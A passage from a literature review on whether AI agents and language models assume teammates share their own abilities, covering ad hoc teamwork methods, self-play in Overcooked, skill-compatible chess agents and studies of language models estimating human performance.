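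The main experiments put seven teammates on a 30 × 30 foraging grid for 200 steps, with 20 runs per setting. OEATE estimated the teammates' parameters with less error than gradient ascent, Bayesian updating or a particle filter. However, the number of tasks completed did not differ significantly between methods in experiments that varied the number of items or the grid size. OEATE helped more in larger teams, where its advantage was sometimes significant. Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues list the lack of a consistent gain in completed tasks among the study's limitations and suggest that accurate models of teammates may not improve performance in the standard test games.

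The estimates also may not have been very accurate. *On-line Estimators for Ad-hoc Task Execution* (do Carmo Alves, Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues, 2023), a short version of the paper, plots parameter errors on a scale from 0.10 to 0.20. The true values were random numbers between 0.5 and 1, so always guessing 0.75 would give an average error of 0.125. An error near the bottom of the scale would be only slightly better. Averaging many random guesses also gives a number close to 0.75, which could explain part of OEATE's advantage over methods that keep a single estimate.

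The results are even weaker evidence about skill, because the reported error is an average over skill level, viewing angle and viewing radius. The paper's target rules choose items by position, by search order or at random, and include neither weight nor skill. A completed task would therefore be evidence about what a teammate could see, but hardly any about what it could lift. OEATE has a proof that its estimates converge on the truth as tasks accumulate, but the proof assumes that a wrong combination of type and parameters predicts correctly only a limited number of times. That assumption fails when a parameter has no effect on the prediction. OEATE also scores its estimators only when a teammate completes a task, so it does no scoring when a robot is stuck beside a box that it can't lift, which would be the clearest sign of low skill.

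### When the library misleads

Type-based methods usually assume that the true type is somewhere in the library, as *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) does explicitly. If it isn't, Bayes' rule still divides a total probability of 1 among the types in the library, and with enough evidence nearly all of it goes to whichever wrong type fits best. Suppose the library contains one type that succeeds 90% of the time and another that succeeds 30% of the time, but the real teammate succeeds 60% of the time. After 60 successes and 40 failures, the odds are about 150,000 to 1 in favour of the 30% type. The agent would be almost certain that the success rate is 30%, half the true value, whereas the Beta learner, which considers every possible rate, would estimate close to 60%.

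Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues tested this by giving the learning agent a library of two types and drawing all its teammates from two others. Team performance did not differ significantly among the four estimation methods. The particle filter had the highest average, and the researchers suggest that acting greedily may work better when none of the models is right. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) adds transfer learning to PLASTIC-Policy so that the agent can adapt what it has already learned to a teammate outside its library, and reports results close to or better than PLASTIC-Policy's.

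An agent that relies on a library of types can also go wrong when its teammate does belong to one of them. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) distinguishes a type from its *instances*, the particular teammates that belong to it. If skill varies among the instances and also affects which response the agent tries on them during training, the agent can learn the wrong response to the type, a problem called *type confounding*. For example, an agent could learn the wrong response to kitchen partners who always start by chopping if, in training, it mostly helped the weak ones and mostly left the strong ones alone.

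| | Strong partner | Weak partner | All training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent helps | 95% success (20 games) | 45% success (80 games) | 55% |
| Agent leaves partner alone | 85% success (80 games) | 30% success (20 games) | 74% |

Helping works better than leaving the partner alone, whether the partner is strong or weak. The pooled results suggest the opposite because the partners the agent left alone were mostly strong ones who would have done well anyway. More training games of the same kind would strengthen the agent's wrong conclusion. To correct it, the agent would have to separate the partners by skill or try both responses equally often with each group.

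### Listing what a partner can and cannot do

Tisnikar and colleagues estimate capability directly. They represent a partner as a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether it can pick up a plate or chop vegetables, and assume these abilities stay the same across tasks. After each task, their method, CE-CM, samples 500 possible lists. For each list, it plans how the pair would have done the task if the list were correct, and it keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It then credits the partner with every ability that appears in more than half of the lists it has kept so far.

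The estimate draws on everything that happens during a task, not just whether it succeeded, so a system can learn even from what the partner never attempts. But a person who leaves a bulky object to a robot may be unable to lift it, or may just prefer another job. CE-CM resolves this ambiguity by assuming that the partner plans well, knows both agents' abilities and can correct the robot when its plan is wrong.

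In a simulated household with 20 abilities, these assumptions held, and CE-CM's estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. As the estimates improved, the share of the robot's actions that the partner had to correct fell from about 75% to below 30% with a fairly capable partner, and to below 5% with a more limited one. The comparison agent always assumed a fully capable partner and never corrected its mistakes. Since the robot could do everything itself, this agent was in effect projecting the robot's abilities onto its partner.

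The results were weaker in a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver dishes. CE-CM still misjudged 18% to 20% of the ten abilities after five tasks. It gave the partner fewer impossible actions, but the rate of corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. The players can share the work in many equally good ways, so knowing a partner's abilities isn't enough to predict its actions.

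Tisnikar and colleagues also recorded 225 games by 15 people playing under the same restrictions. People rarely followed the single plan that CE-CM predicted, and CE-CM got 46% to 75% of their abilities wrong. A variant that compares each list with many plans reduced this to between 27% and 39%. For two of the three kinds of partner, however, the variant did only slightly better than an agent that assumed they could do everything. Those partners lacked three of the ten abilities, so such an agent would have gotten 30% wrong, while the variant got 29% and 27% wrong.

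Some systems learn a partner's proficiency from direct feedback about whether it completed its assigned work. Tisnikar and colleagues place these systems in the literature on task allocation, where a central planner tells everyone what to do. Having a central planner rules them out of ad hoc teamwork, but a language model that delegates coding tasks is in a similar position to that planner.

### Language models as observers and teammates

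In *RECOLLAB*, Wallace, Siddique and Cao (2025) used GPT-5 to identify a partner's type in Overcooked. They trained five types of partner by changing the reward. One earned only the standard reward, three earned extra for filling pots, picking up plates or serving soup, and one earned a mixture. In each game, software turned the first 20 of 400 steps into a written summary, including details such as how long the partner stood near the serving window. GPT-5's prompt contained this summary, a description of how each type usually behaves, and the five most similar games from a labelled collection. After GPT-5 classified the partner, the agent used a policy trained to work with that type for the rest of the game. The table gives the classification accuracy and the average reward per game.

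| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved games (ReCollab) | 92%, 121 | 77%, 182 | 96%, 146 |
| GPT-5 without them | 66%, 103 | 39%, 150 | 35%, 66 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119 | 69%, 201 | 58%, 134 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 130 | 69%, 201 | 81%, 140 |
| One fixed policy, no classification | 46 | 190 | 44 |
| Agent told the true type | 188 | 272 | 188 |

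The retrieved games greatly improved accuracy. But logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier given the same kind of measurements, was more accurate than ReCollab in one kitchen and earned more reward in two. In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab was the most accurate method but earned slightly less reward than an agent that never adapted. Each figure comes from only five runs, so small differences in reward may be noise.

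ReCollab measures whether GPT-5 can recognise a partner's style of play and how much reward the team earns, but not how well GPT-5 estimates a partner's ability. A partner trained to favour serving may be just as good at filling pots, and GPT-5 never had to predict what any partner would fail at.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) varied teammates' ability by pairing strong language models with weak ones. Two models had to find a route through a 6 × 6 maze, each with a map that hid about half the squares. They could talk freely for up to 50 turns but had to agree on every move. They scored 1 if they reached the goal and 0 if they got no closer to it. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone with both maps.

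In mixed pairs, the result depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 opened, it typically set out a coordinate system, asked for the missing squares and proposed the next steps. In an example where GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's looser style and planned only a little way ahead. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of two weak models, but bringing o3 in after they had been talking for several turns helped less.

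A model that recognised its partner's weakness might have insisted on a clear system regardless of which model spoke first. But o3 could also have judged its partner correctly and still ended up copying its style, and we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Davidson and colleagues ask whether agents can recognise which of them is more capable and defer to it, but their main results measure only team success, not either model's estimate of the other's ability. The models also had no outcome feedback to learn from, because each maze was a separate conversation and a third model, GPT-4.1, graded the route after that conversation ended.

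## Do agents trained by self-play expect partners as skilled as themselves?

In *self-play*, an agent trains by playing with or against copies of itself. Because these copies are the only partners that affect its reward, the agent can learn to act as though its partner were as skilled as it is without estimating the partner's ability.

Suppose a robot can choose between a solo job that earns 4 points and a joint job that earns 10, but only if its partner does its half. With a partner that succeeds 90% of the time, the joint job earns 9 points on average, so it is the better choice. With a partner that succeeds 30% of the time, it earns only 3, so the solo job is better. If the robot trains with copies of itself until both succeed 90% of the time, it will learn to choose the joint job. It had weak partners early in training, but only while it was equally weak, so it never learned what to do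 when only its partner is weak.

*S*(π, π′) is the average reward when the agent follows policy π and its partner follows π′. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises *S*(π, π), so any improvement in the agent also improves its partner. The usual way to avoid this is to maximise the average of *S*(π, π′) over a varied set of partners.

Wrongly expecting other players to be as skilled as itself hurts an agent less in competitive games than in cooperative ones. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent picks a move that guarantees at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner picks a move that could earn 8 points, but it gets 1 if the partner blunders,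 which is the worst possible result.

### Self-play agents with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested this in five kitchens of a simplified version of Overcooked, where each delivered soup earned 20 points. They trained some agents by self-play and others in small populations whose members played with one another. They also trained two networks to imitate recorded human play. They used one as a training partner for a third kind of agent and the other as a substitute for a person in the tests.

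The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. Part of the drop was unavoidable because the stand-in was a weaker player than the copies. But an agent trained with the stand-in did much better with it, so the self-play agents were also failing to make good use of their partner. The agent trained with the other human model came closer to that agent's score than the self-play agents did.

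With 60 real people, the differences were smaller. The agent trained with a human model did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) after the researchers removed 41 games, many with players who seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooperating. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

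Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's own policy to predict what people would do, and the self-play policies gave poor predictions. The researchers conclude that self-play agents expect others to be like themselves, but the test shows only that people didn't play like the agents. A self-play agent makes no separate prediction about its partner, so any expectation is implicit in how it acts.

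Some of the failures had little to do with skill. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they walked round the kitchen in only one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. These are *conventions*, arbitrary choices that work only if both players make the same one. A planning program that Carroll and colleagues tested came closer to assuming that its partner was as skilled as itself. At every step it worked out the best joint plan for two near-perfect players, took the first action, and planned again, keeping the same assumption even when its partner fell behind. Much of its drop in score seemed to come from expecting its partner to move as efficiently as possible, when people played much more slowly.

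Mismatched conventions alone can sharply lower a team's score. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for ten self-play runs in Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game. In one kitchen, agents averaged 172 with copies of themselves and 36 with agents from the other runs, which had trained in the same way. In four of the six kitchens, the average with agents from other runs was below zero. So a self-play agent's poor score with a new partner doesn't show that it overrated the partner's skill.

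### Adding weaker partners to training

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The method trains an agent with partners that vary in both conventions and skill. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved three versions of each: one before any training, one when it earned half its final reward, and one at the end. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to play with them. Because the partners no longer learned, the new agent had to do all the adapting.

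To find out which component mattered, they also trained agents with only the 32 finished experts. The table shows the average number of soups the pair delivered per game across five kitchens.

| Training partners | With a model of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and their earlier versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Experts only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
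| Experts only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

This comparison separates skill from convention better than the self-play results do. The agent in the "experts only" row had trained with partners that followed 32 sets of conventions, but never with a weak partner, and its team delivered almost nothing when its partner was weak. An untrained partner acts more or less at random, so the trained agent must have done most of the work behind the 8.6 deliveries in the top row.

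Another possible explanation is that training with half-trained agents, which also stand still and wander into odd places, teaches an agent to cope with unfamiliar situations in general. People playing the game rarely moved either, and Strouse and colleagues point out that ordinary self-play agents never see partners like this in training. In games with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than any of the alternatives, and people preferred it as a partner.

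The agent could have achieved these results without estimating anyone's skill. It had a memory, so it could have learned to recognise weak partners and take over from them, but it could also have learned a single self-reliant way of playing that worked tolerably with everyone. Strouse and colleagues measured deliveries and preferences, which can't show which of these the agent learned.

Training with partners of varying skill also leaves out other ways partners differ, such as in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every partner trained for reward learns to make onion soup, so a Fictitious Co-Play agent disrupts the plans of a person who prefers tomatoes.

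### When it helps to assume that others are like oneself

Some systems use projection on purpose. The agents in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) infer another player's hidden goal by finding a goal that would have led them to act as that player did. Each agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and produces a probability for each action. After each move, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and adjusts its guess ten times to make the action it just saw more probable.

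In one test, two players collected coins of three colours, and each player was secretly assigned a colour. Their shared reward was the square of the number of coins collected in the first player's colour, plus the square of the number in the second player's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Collecting four, four and none scores 32 points, while four, two and two scores 16, so knowing the partner's colour helps. Agents that used themselves as a model of their partner learned to collect clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the third colour. Two rival designs predicted about half of the partner's actions correctly but collected as many coins of the third colour as of the partner's, so here too the predictions did not lead to good decisions.

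In three games, agents using Raileanu and colleagues' method inferred the other player's goal correctly in roughly 60% to 80% of episodes. The method works when players have different goals but would act alike if they had the same one. In a game where one player had to hold a door open for the other, it worked only because every agent had learned both roles. The method can't represent a player who wants the orange coin but is bad at reaching it, so an agent using it would tend to treat clumsy moves as evidence of a different goal. Raileanu and colleagues leave players unlike the agent to future work.

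### Chess with a much weaker teammate

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, studied partners of very unequal skill. Their strong player was Leela, an open-source version of the self-play chess program AlphaZero, running at well above human strength. The weak player was Maia 1100, a network trained to imitate people rated around 1100 on the website Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile. A team of one strong and one weak player controlled each side of the board, in one of two games:

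- In *tag team*, a coin flip before every move decides which teammate makes it, and they can't consult.
- In *hand and brain*, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with it.

The researchers built three replacements for Leela. The *tree agent* adds search to Maia, using only Maia's own estimates of likely moves and winning chances. The *expector agent* has models of the other players. In tag team, it considers every combination of who might make the next two moves and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece. The *attuned agent* is Leela trained further on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

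The table shows each replacement's share of wins against Leela, counting a draw as half a win. In the first two columns, both teams also include Maia 1100, so a score above 50% means the replacement was a better teammate for Maia than Leela was.

| Strong player | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
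| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The expector and attuned agents have a separate version for each team game, and the last column is for the tag-team versions. The attuned agent's hand-and-brain version scored 4.5% alone.)

All three agents beat Leela when playing with a weak partner, but lost heavily to it in ordinary chess. A second Maia scored poorly in the strong role, so being weak isn't enough to make an agent a good partner for a weak player. In the expector's tag-team games, its own moves gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the Maia on its team gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team.

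Some of that gap came from making the other team's Maia blunder. A version of the expector that planned only to trap the opposing Maia scored 62.5%, while one that planned only to help its own Maia scored 57.0%. The attuned agent induced more errors in the opposing Maia than Leela did, but it had no detectable short-term effect on its own partner's play beyond Leela's. These scores therefore measure how well an agent allows for weak players on both teams, not just how well it supports a teammate.

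### Estimating skill or suiting one partner?

The attuned agent is the most relevant of the three because it learned from results. Leela had trained on ordinary chess against itself, where strong moves always followed strong moves. The attuned agent's training games included Maia's blunders, so it could learn that some positions are good for Leela but bad for a team in which Maia also moves. It also learned to predict Maia's moves. A variant trained only on Leela's moves was much stronger alone, at 36.5%, but scored only 52% in tag team.

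However, the weak player in those games was always Maia 1100. A fixed adjustment for that one partner would have earned as much reward as estimating the partner's skill, so training did not favor estimating it. Hamade and colleagues also tested other weak players, and the results suggest that the agents had learned a fixed adjustment. With Maia 1900, which imitates players at about the 83rd percentile, the attuned agent's score fell to 51.5% in tag team and 37.5% in hand and brain. Versions trained for Maia 1900 scored 53% and 54%. These versions still beat Leela when paired with Maia 1100, perhaps because playing too cautiously with a weak partner hurts results less than setting traps that a better player won't fall into.

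A second test held skill roughly constant. The researchers weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess program, to about Maia 1100's level, but it played in a very different style. With this partner, the attuned agent scored 44%, worse than Leela. If the agent had been responding to skill alone, it should have scored about as well with Stockfish as with Maia 1100.

Approximate models of a partner can still be useful. Hamade and colleagues gave the expector the Maia model closest in rating to each of 23 Lichess players and paired it with networks imitating those players. Its median score was 53.3%, and it significantly outperformed Leela when paired with 18 of the 23 networks. But the researchers chose the model using each player's known rating, so the agent never had to work out how good its partner was.

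### Adapting to unfamiliar partners

More recent systems try to recognise a new partner during play. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to compress stretches of Overcooked play into points in a *latent space* that help predict the partner's next actions. It then groups the points into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trains an agent to respond to partners generated from each cluster.

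With a new partner, the agent reweighs the clusters after every action, much as type-based systems do with their library of types. It then redistributes a small fraction of the total weight equally among the clusters, which keeps every strategy possible in case the partner changes. Suppose there are two clusters, and each of 20 actions is four times as likely under the first. With plain Bayesian updating, the agent would need to see 20 equally strong actions favoring the second cluster to return to even odds. If it redistributes 2% of the weight after every action, three such actions put the second cluster ahead.

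With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners, this agent averaged 431 points, compared with 323 for an earlier method that also generates training partners and 195 for an agent trained on the same populations without either technique. It also achieved the highest team scores in a study with 119 people. But in a kitchen with rigidly separate roles, it scored 28 with the artificial partners, while the simplest agent scored 70. The test partners differed mainly in which jobs they preferred, so the scores show adaptation to strategy more than to skill. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) similarly aims to infer a partner's intent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead widens the range of suboptimal partners in training by blocking some game states to create virtual variants of the game.

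The best evidence that an agent trained with varied partners can represent their skill comes from Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained an agent across many generated kitchens with partners saved early, midway and late in training. The agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. A simple classifier could then identify the partner's training stage from the agent's internal state more accurately than chance, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. The classifier could not do this with an agent trained only by self-play across many kitchens.

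When people played with the agent, the same classifier's output loosely tracked how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also behaved differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, apparently relying on the partner to add another. With a less trained partner, it tended to walk to a pot that its own onion would fill, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

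Self-play alone gave agents no reason to learn this, but it falls short of a capability estimate because the classifier distinguishes three broad stages, not probabilities of success at particular tasks. The classifier's accuracy shows that the network contains information about skill. The onion example only suggests that the agent uses that information, since it comes from one chosen situation. The self-play agent lacked both the varied partners and the prediction task, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Zhang and colleagues also note that the internal state captures broad skill better than it captures what a particular partner is about to do.

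Language models can avoid some of self-play's problems without varied partners. Chirra and colleagues asked four models from 2026 to write programs that play Overcooked V2. The models could test their programs only by having them play with themselves, but were told to write players that would work with independently written partners. In the kitchen where ordinary self-play agents had fallen from 172 to 36, players written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 with players from its other runs. With unfamiliar partners, all four models' players outscored every earlier method in all six kitchens, although Claude Opus 5's players still fell from 209 to 120 in one kitchen.

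As in ordinary self-play, the feedback came from playing with copies, but the models also had general knowledge and a description of the partners they should prepare for. This was enough to avoid most clashes between conventions. But the partners were also written by equally capable models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the code would work well with a much weaker partner.

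## What do language models assume about others' abilities before any feedback?

A language model that delegates to an unfamiliar partner has to start with an assumption about what the partner can do. That assumption may be based on the model's own ability, but it could also reflect general optimism or outdated knowledge about other models.

### Telling projection from other errors

Some tasks are easier for everyone, so even accurate forecasts of others' success would tend to be higher for tasks the model can do itself. That pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a model assumes others share its abilities. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, measured how often models and students make the same mistakes. They gave Llama and Qwen models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. Each question had three wrong options, so a model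 choosing among them at random would match the students' most common mistake about a third of the time. When the models answered wrongly, they matched it about 49% to 59% of the time. A model could therefore predict students' mistakes better than chance by reporting its own, without knowing anything about students.

The informative tasks are those on which the predictor and the target get different results. Suppose the strong model in the delegation example passes 90 of 100 tasks, the weaker one passes 40, and both pass 39. If the strong model projects, it will give high forecasts for the 51 tasks only it passes and a low forecast for the one task only the weaker model passes. But a model that is optimistic about everyone will also give high forecasts for the 51, and we can't conclude much from one task.

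A better test uses two predictors with opposite strengths. Suppose A passes 90% of algebra tasks and 30% of law tasks, B does the reverse, and the target passes 40% of each.

| How the predictors forecast | A, algebra | A, law | B, algebra | B, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| By projecting their own ability | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| With general optimism | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
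| From memories of an older, weaker version of the target | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Only projection makes A and B disagree in opposite directions about the same target. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because both subjects are equally hard for the target. A's better grasp of algebra might also affect its forecasts, but it should move them toward 40%, not 90%.

The bottom row describes a problem specific to language models. A model's information about other models comes mostly from text written before its training ended, so it may include nothing about the target, or cover only a weaker predecessor. When the predictor is strong, this gap lowers its forecasts while projection raises them. The two effects could cancel and produce a forecast that looks well informed. Hiding the target's name would keep the predictor from using outdated information about the target, but would also keep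 it from using anything helpful.

### Estimating what students find hard

The largest comparison of models' expectations with real results concerns students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (December 2025), Li, Chen and colleagues asked 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, to rate the difficulty of about 4,200 exam questions. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests, and the verbal and math sections of the SAT, the US college admission test. All had difficulty ratings based on students' actual answers.

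The models were poor at ranking the questions by difficulty. Their order had an average correlation of 0.28 with the students' order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for the medical questions. Stronger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the highest average, 0.44, while GPT-5 scored 0.34. The ratings also clustered towards the easy end of the scale, which Li and colleagues interpret as the models overestimating students. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, so they shared much of their error.

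Li and colleagues then had the models answer the questions themselves. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. The researchers used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the models as a group. This estimate correlated with difficulty for students at between 0.13 and 0.39, depending on the exam. They describe this as a worse match than the models' explicit ratings, but the average across the four exams is 0.28, the same as for the ratings. The average model's ratings therefore predicted difficulty for students no better than the models' own pattern of mistakes did.

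Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would. GPT-5 still got 93.9% of the medical questions right, compared with 94.6% normally, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 96.1% to 96.6%. Most score changes in the study were about a percentage point or less. They call this failure to imitate a weak student the "curse of knowledge", psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging someone who doesn't know it.

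A model that can't imitate a weak student may still be able to estimate what one can do, just as a teacher who can't write a convincing wrong proof may still know which pupils will get stuck. The prompts also deliberately said little about what a weak student is like and gave no examples of students' errors. When the models instead rated difficulty from the viewpoints of weak, average and strong students, averaging those ratings with the ordinary ones raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation.

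The models' difficulty ratings look more like general optimism about students than question-by-question projection of their own abilities. If the models had judged each question by whether they could answer it themselves, they would have rated the questions they got wrong as harder. They did so only slightly. When their ratings were used to distinguish the questions they got wrong from those they got right, the average AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5's was 0.67.

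However, the models were given the correct answer before rating each question, which could have hidden projection. A model that would have failed a question might rate it as easy after reading the answer. Repeating the study with the answers removed from half the questions would help settle this. If a model rated the same question as easier for students when it had the answer, its own knowledge would be affecting its estimates of what they can do.

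### Using knowledge that a character lacks

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, October 2026) used this kind of comparison for knowledge rather than ability. Zhang had models play characters in 480 short scenes that contained information the character couldn't perceive. In one, two mechanics say in Spanish that someone has hidden a mirror in the warehouse, and a companion asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. The model should answer as if it couldn't understand the Spanish.

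Each scene had a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as which object was hidden and where. Zhang counted how often replies used the fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they used the twin's. A guess is equally likely to match either fact, so guesses cancel out on average.

Eleven open-weight models with up to 40 billion parameters used facts hidden from a character far more often than guessing would explain. The excess was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang asked directly whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven models answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes. Even in the scenes the models got right, the excess was still 68 points. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. In tests with four of the models, changing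 the hidden location shifted the characters' choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points.

Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, stayed at 9 points or below in all the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points for foreign speech at its lowest reasoning effort, but only 3 at high effort. Success could also depend on incidental prompt details. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene description.

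This is evidence of projected knowledge, which is different from projected ability. In the software project, the strong model projects knowledge if it writes "fix the bug we discussed" to a model that never saw the discussion. Sending the missing information solves that problem. The strong model projects ability if it gives full instructions and wrongly expects the weaker model to be able to follow them, which sending information doesn't solve.

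Zhang's models also did not forecast how the characters would perform. Their replies may reflect the conventions of fiction as much as any view of the character, because novels often translate foreign speech for the reader. When Zhang asked the models to write the same line in the role of the scene's author, they used the hidden facts nearly as often.

### Expecting people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) looked at a different assumption, using 9,831 choices people had already made between gambles. A typical problem might offer a certain $40 or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but many people prefer the certain $40. The researchers asked five models to predict what a person would choose. The most capable were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

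When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option worth more on average. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions followed the rule much less closely (0.28), but they also matched people's choices less well (0.48). GPT-4 Turbo without reasoning sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

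GPT-4o may have predicted people's choices by projecting its own onto them. When Liu and colleagues told it to make the choices itself, as a simulated participant, its choices correlated with the rule at 0.90, close to the 0.94 for its predictions about people. It may also have treated a question about people as an arithmetic problem once it started calculating. When asked to predict how monkeys would choose, it forecast less rational choices, which were closer to what people had done. So it could represent a chooser who doesn't maximise, but it didn't do so by default for people.

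The assumption may also come from people. Liu and colleagues had models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet, and compared their rankings with those of human volunteers. GPT-4o's rankings, produced with step-by-step reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with the volunteers'. People also interpret others' choices as rational, even though their own often aren't. A model could have learned this assumption from human writing, without relying on its own behaviour.

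Testing newer models might help separate the explanations. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that models' own answers in preference-based tasks become more human-like as models become larger or more advanced. If models project their own answers onto people, their predictions of people's gambles should become more human-like too.

A model can overestimate people's rationality without overestimating their ability. Someone who takes the certain $40 may know that the gamble is worth more on average but dislike risk.

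### Low guesses in the beauty contest

Ability matters more in the *beauty contest*, a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects random picks averaging 50 should choose about 33. One who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and so on towards 0. Economists call the number of these reasoning steps a player takes the player's *level*. Everyone choosing 0 is the *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own choice.

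*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) had five models play against opponents described as the people in earlier experiments. Students in Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment guessed 36.7 on average. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises the models' guesses as around 18, but in the version describing Nagel's students they varied widely and averaged about 16. The last column of the table shows what the 17 other players would have to average for each guess to be the best one.

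| Player | Average guess | Implied average of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 2.8 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 34 |
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 56 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models see their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the models overrated people. The best guess against Nagel's students would have been about 24, so the two GPT models were nearly right, while the students misjudged their opponents. Claude and Gemini expected somewhat too much of the students, and only Llama was far off.

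These implied averages are beliefs only if the models based their guesses on what they expected others to do. The beauty contest is a textbook example, so a model could have answered 0 because it remembered the equilibrium. Alekseenko and colleagues partly tested this by rewriting the game as a television challenge in which contestants put stones into a pot. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o made nearly the same guesses as before against Nagel's students, and Llama's average fell to exactly 0. The models therefore didn't need the familiar wording to guess low, although a capable model could have recognised the game in its new form.

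The models also changed their guesses to suit their opponents, which a memorised equilibrium can't explain. GPT-4o guessed 8.6 on average against people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and 30.4 against people with low scores. Gemini's averages were 0.4 and 24.9. However, descriptions of these experiments may also have been in the models' training data, so the models could have recalled that clever players choose lower numbers.

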